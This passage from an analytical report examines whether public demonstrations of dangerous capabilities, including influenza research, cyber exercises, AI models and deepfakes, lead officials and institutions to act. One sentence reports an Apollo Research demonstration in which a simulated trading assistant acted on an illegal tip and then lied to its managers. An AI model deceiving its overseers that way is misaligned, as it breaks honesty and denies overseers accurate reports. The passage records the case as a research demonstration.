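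The board wanted public health researchers to receive the missing details, but the government had no workable way to decide who qualified or to get the information to them. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay, partly because nobody had found a practical way to share a redacted version. In March, the advisory board reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both were published in full by the end of June.

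The pause lasted about a year in the end, and officials used some of it to write stricter rules for funding and reviewing such research, in response to the risk of laboratory accidents and misuse. It did not produce a vaccine or a stockpile against the altered virus, which no one could have made in 60 days anyway. Supporters of publication argued that withholding the relevant changes would also hinder defenders, because knowing them would help people who monitor birds for dangerous strains.

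Wittmann and colleagues had two advantages over the influenza researchers. Their problem was a gap in software rather than a virus, and they settled who could fix it and who could see the details before the public argument began. In 2011, Fouchier announced a frightening result before a system of restricted access existed, and officials then tried to create one while journalists and governments watched. AI developers could copy Wittmann's approach for some findings, but it takes months of preparation and a trusted organisation willing to run the access system.

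### What officials do after a demonstration

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was only a demonstration for most of the world, but officials reacted quickly. Bloomberg reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks that April to discuss the danger. Later responses included testing by the Bank of England and an exercise on classified systems.

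A test is more useful than a meeting because it can show which defences fail, but neither reduces harm until someone repairs the defences. The banks were also a favourable audience because they have money and security staff, and regulators can follow up with them. JPMorganChase also had access to the model, so its later behaviour can't show how a bank responds to a demonstration alone.

Demonstrations to officials can also lead them to restrict a model rather than prepare for it. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This shows that officials will act on a danger before the public can use the model, but blocking a model in secret does not help institutions such as hospitals prepare for that danger.

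Older demonstrations have a longer record of what followed. In June 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA team playing a hostile state broke into US Defense Department networks using only tools that anyone could get. Fred Kaplan's account in *Dark Territory* (2016) suggests that the exercise shook senior officials, but that when teenagers broke into military computers in February 1998, the department was still arguing about who should be in charge. The department created its first joint task force for defending its networks 18 months after the exercise, so the task force followed both a demonstration and a real intrusion.

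A 2007 test at the Idaho National Laboratory, called Aurora, was more dramatic and seems to have achieved less. Engineers destroyed a large diesel generator using only commands sent over a network, and CNN broadcast the video that September. Electricity companies received official advice about the problem, and suitable protective equipment existed, but years later Joe Weiss, a specialist in industrial control systems, was still complaining that few companies had installed it. Some engineers doubted that the test was realistic, and the companies would have had to pay for protection against an attack that nobody had yet carried out.

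AI demonstrations have a shorter and more ambiguous history. According to Bloomberg, the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande, who had tested Anthropic's chatbot, took a box of test tubes to a White House meeting in 2023 to make the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons more concrete. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included measures to strengthen DNA screening. Biosecurity experts had wanted these measures for years, so the demonstration may have helped get an existing proposal into the order rather than prompting a new one. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

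Researchers also demonstrated AI risks at the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Apollo Research showed a simulated trading assistant that acted on an illegal tip and then lied about it to its managers. Governments signed a joint declaration on AI safety there, but diplomats had negotiated the text beforehand, so the demonstrations can't explain it. Many demonstrations look more influential than they were because organisers tend to arrange them for audiences who already plan to act.

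### The missing experiments

Few experiments test whether demonstrating an AI capability changes what people believe, and hardly any seem to test what officials do afterwards. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick came close to testing the effect on the public. They showed about 2,000 people in Britain the fake video of Barack Obama that Jordan Peele had made as a warning. Some saw the full version, in which Peele reveals the trick and explains the danger, while others saw a short clip without the explanation.

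Few people in any group believed that Obama had said the words, but about 28% of those who saw the full video were unsure, compared with 35% to 37% of those who saw a clip. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. These results, like those of the inoculation trials, favour showing a fake with an explanation. The experiment had no group that saw nothing, so it can't show whether the full video was better than no demonstration, and it didn't test whether people later became harder to fool.

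Descriptions of danger can change opinions too. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Reading headlines about catastrophic AI risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present problems such as bias. However, changing opinions is easier than changing budgets, and the participants did not run any systems or organizations that they could have protected.

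Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI grew, and a majority of Republican officials came to support it. Many officials still felt poorly prepared to make decisions about AI. The change may be due to ChatGPT, the news coverage or both, and the survey had no comparison group of officials who were unaware of the release. The results are evidence that officials' views can change within a year, but not that a demonstration without release would have changed them less.

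Research on health warnings gives some guidance on what a demonstration should include. In *Appealing to fear*, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages had a modest average effect (0.29 standard deviations) on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. Most of the studies concerned individuals deciding about their own health, and people deciding for an institution, such as hospital managers, may respond differently.

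The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give some agencies or companies a live demonstration and others a written briefing with the same facts, then count how many in each group had fixed the problem six months later. Participants in a third group could try the capability themselves in a controlled setting, which would show how much firsthand use adds to a warning.

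### What the effective warnings shared

The cases have something in common, but people chose which ones to disclose, and private warnings that failed are much less likely to become public.

| Warning | Ready remedy | Named recipient | Credible source | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening, 2023–25 | Software updates | Makers of the programs | Researchers who shared their evidence | Updates before publication |
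| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | Better organisation and monitoring | The Defense Department | An official exercise on its own networks | A task force after 18 months, and after a real intrusion |
| Aurora, 2007 | Protective equipment | Electricity companies | A national laboratory, though some engineers doubted the test | Few installations |
| H5N1, 2011–12 | None in the time available | Nobody in particular | Leading virologists | New research rules, then full publication |
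| Encryption, 2026 | Post-quantum standards | National security systems, then everyone | The NSA, which many cryptographers distrust | Early commitments, with no data on migration |

The warning about DNA screening went to the people responsible, with a fix they could install and evidence they could check. The H5N1 warning was just as believable but gave no one in particular anything to do. Credibility seems to depend less on a source's reputation than on whether the recipient can test the claim. An organisation that reads about a secret weakness has to trust the agency that announced it, but it has little reason to doubt a break-in that it watches on its own network.

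Aurora shows that these features do not guarantee action. The electricity companies had a remedy and knew that the advice was for them, but they had to pay for it themselves, and no customer would have noticed the improvement. Lloyds likewise kept its voice check after a journalist used an AI voice to get past it. A regulator could have changed those incentives by setting a deadline, as Project Zero does for software makers.

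After the December warning about encryption, most organisations outside government know which kind of cryptography to adopt, but nobody has officially told them which systems to replace first or required them to do it by a particular date. NIST's promised timetable could settle both the order and the deadline for many of them without revealing how the attack works.
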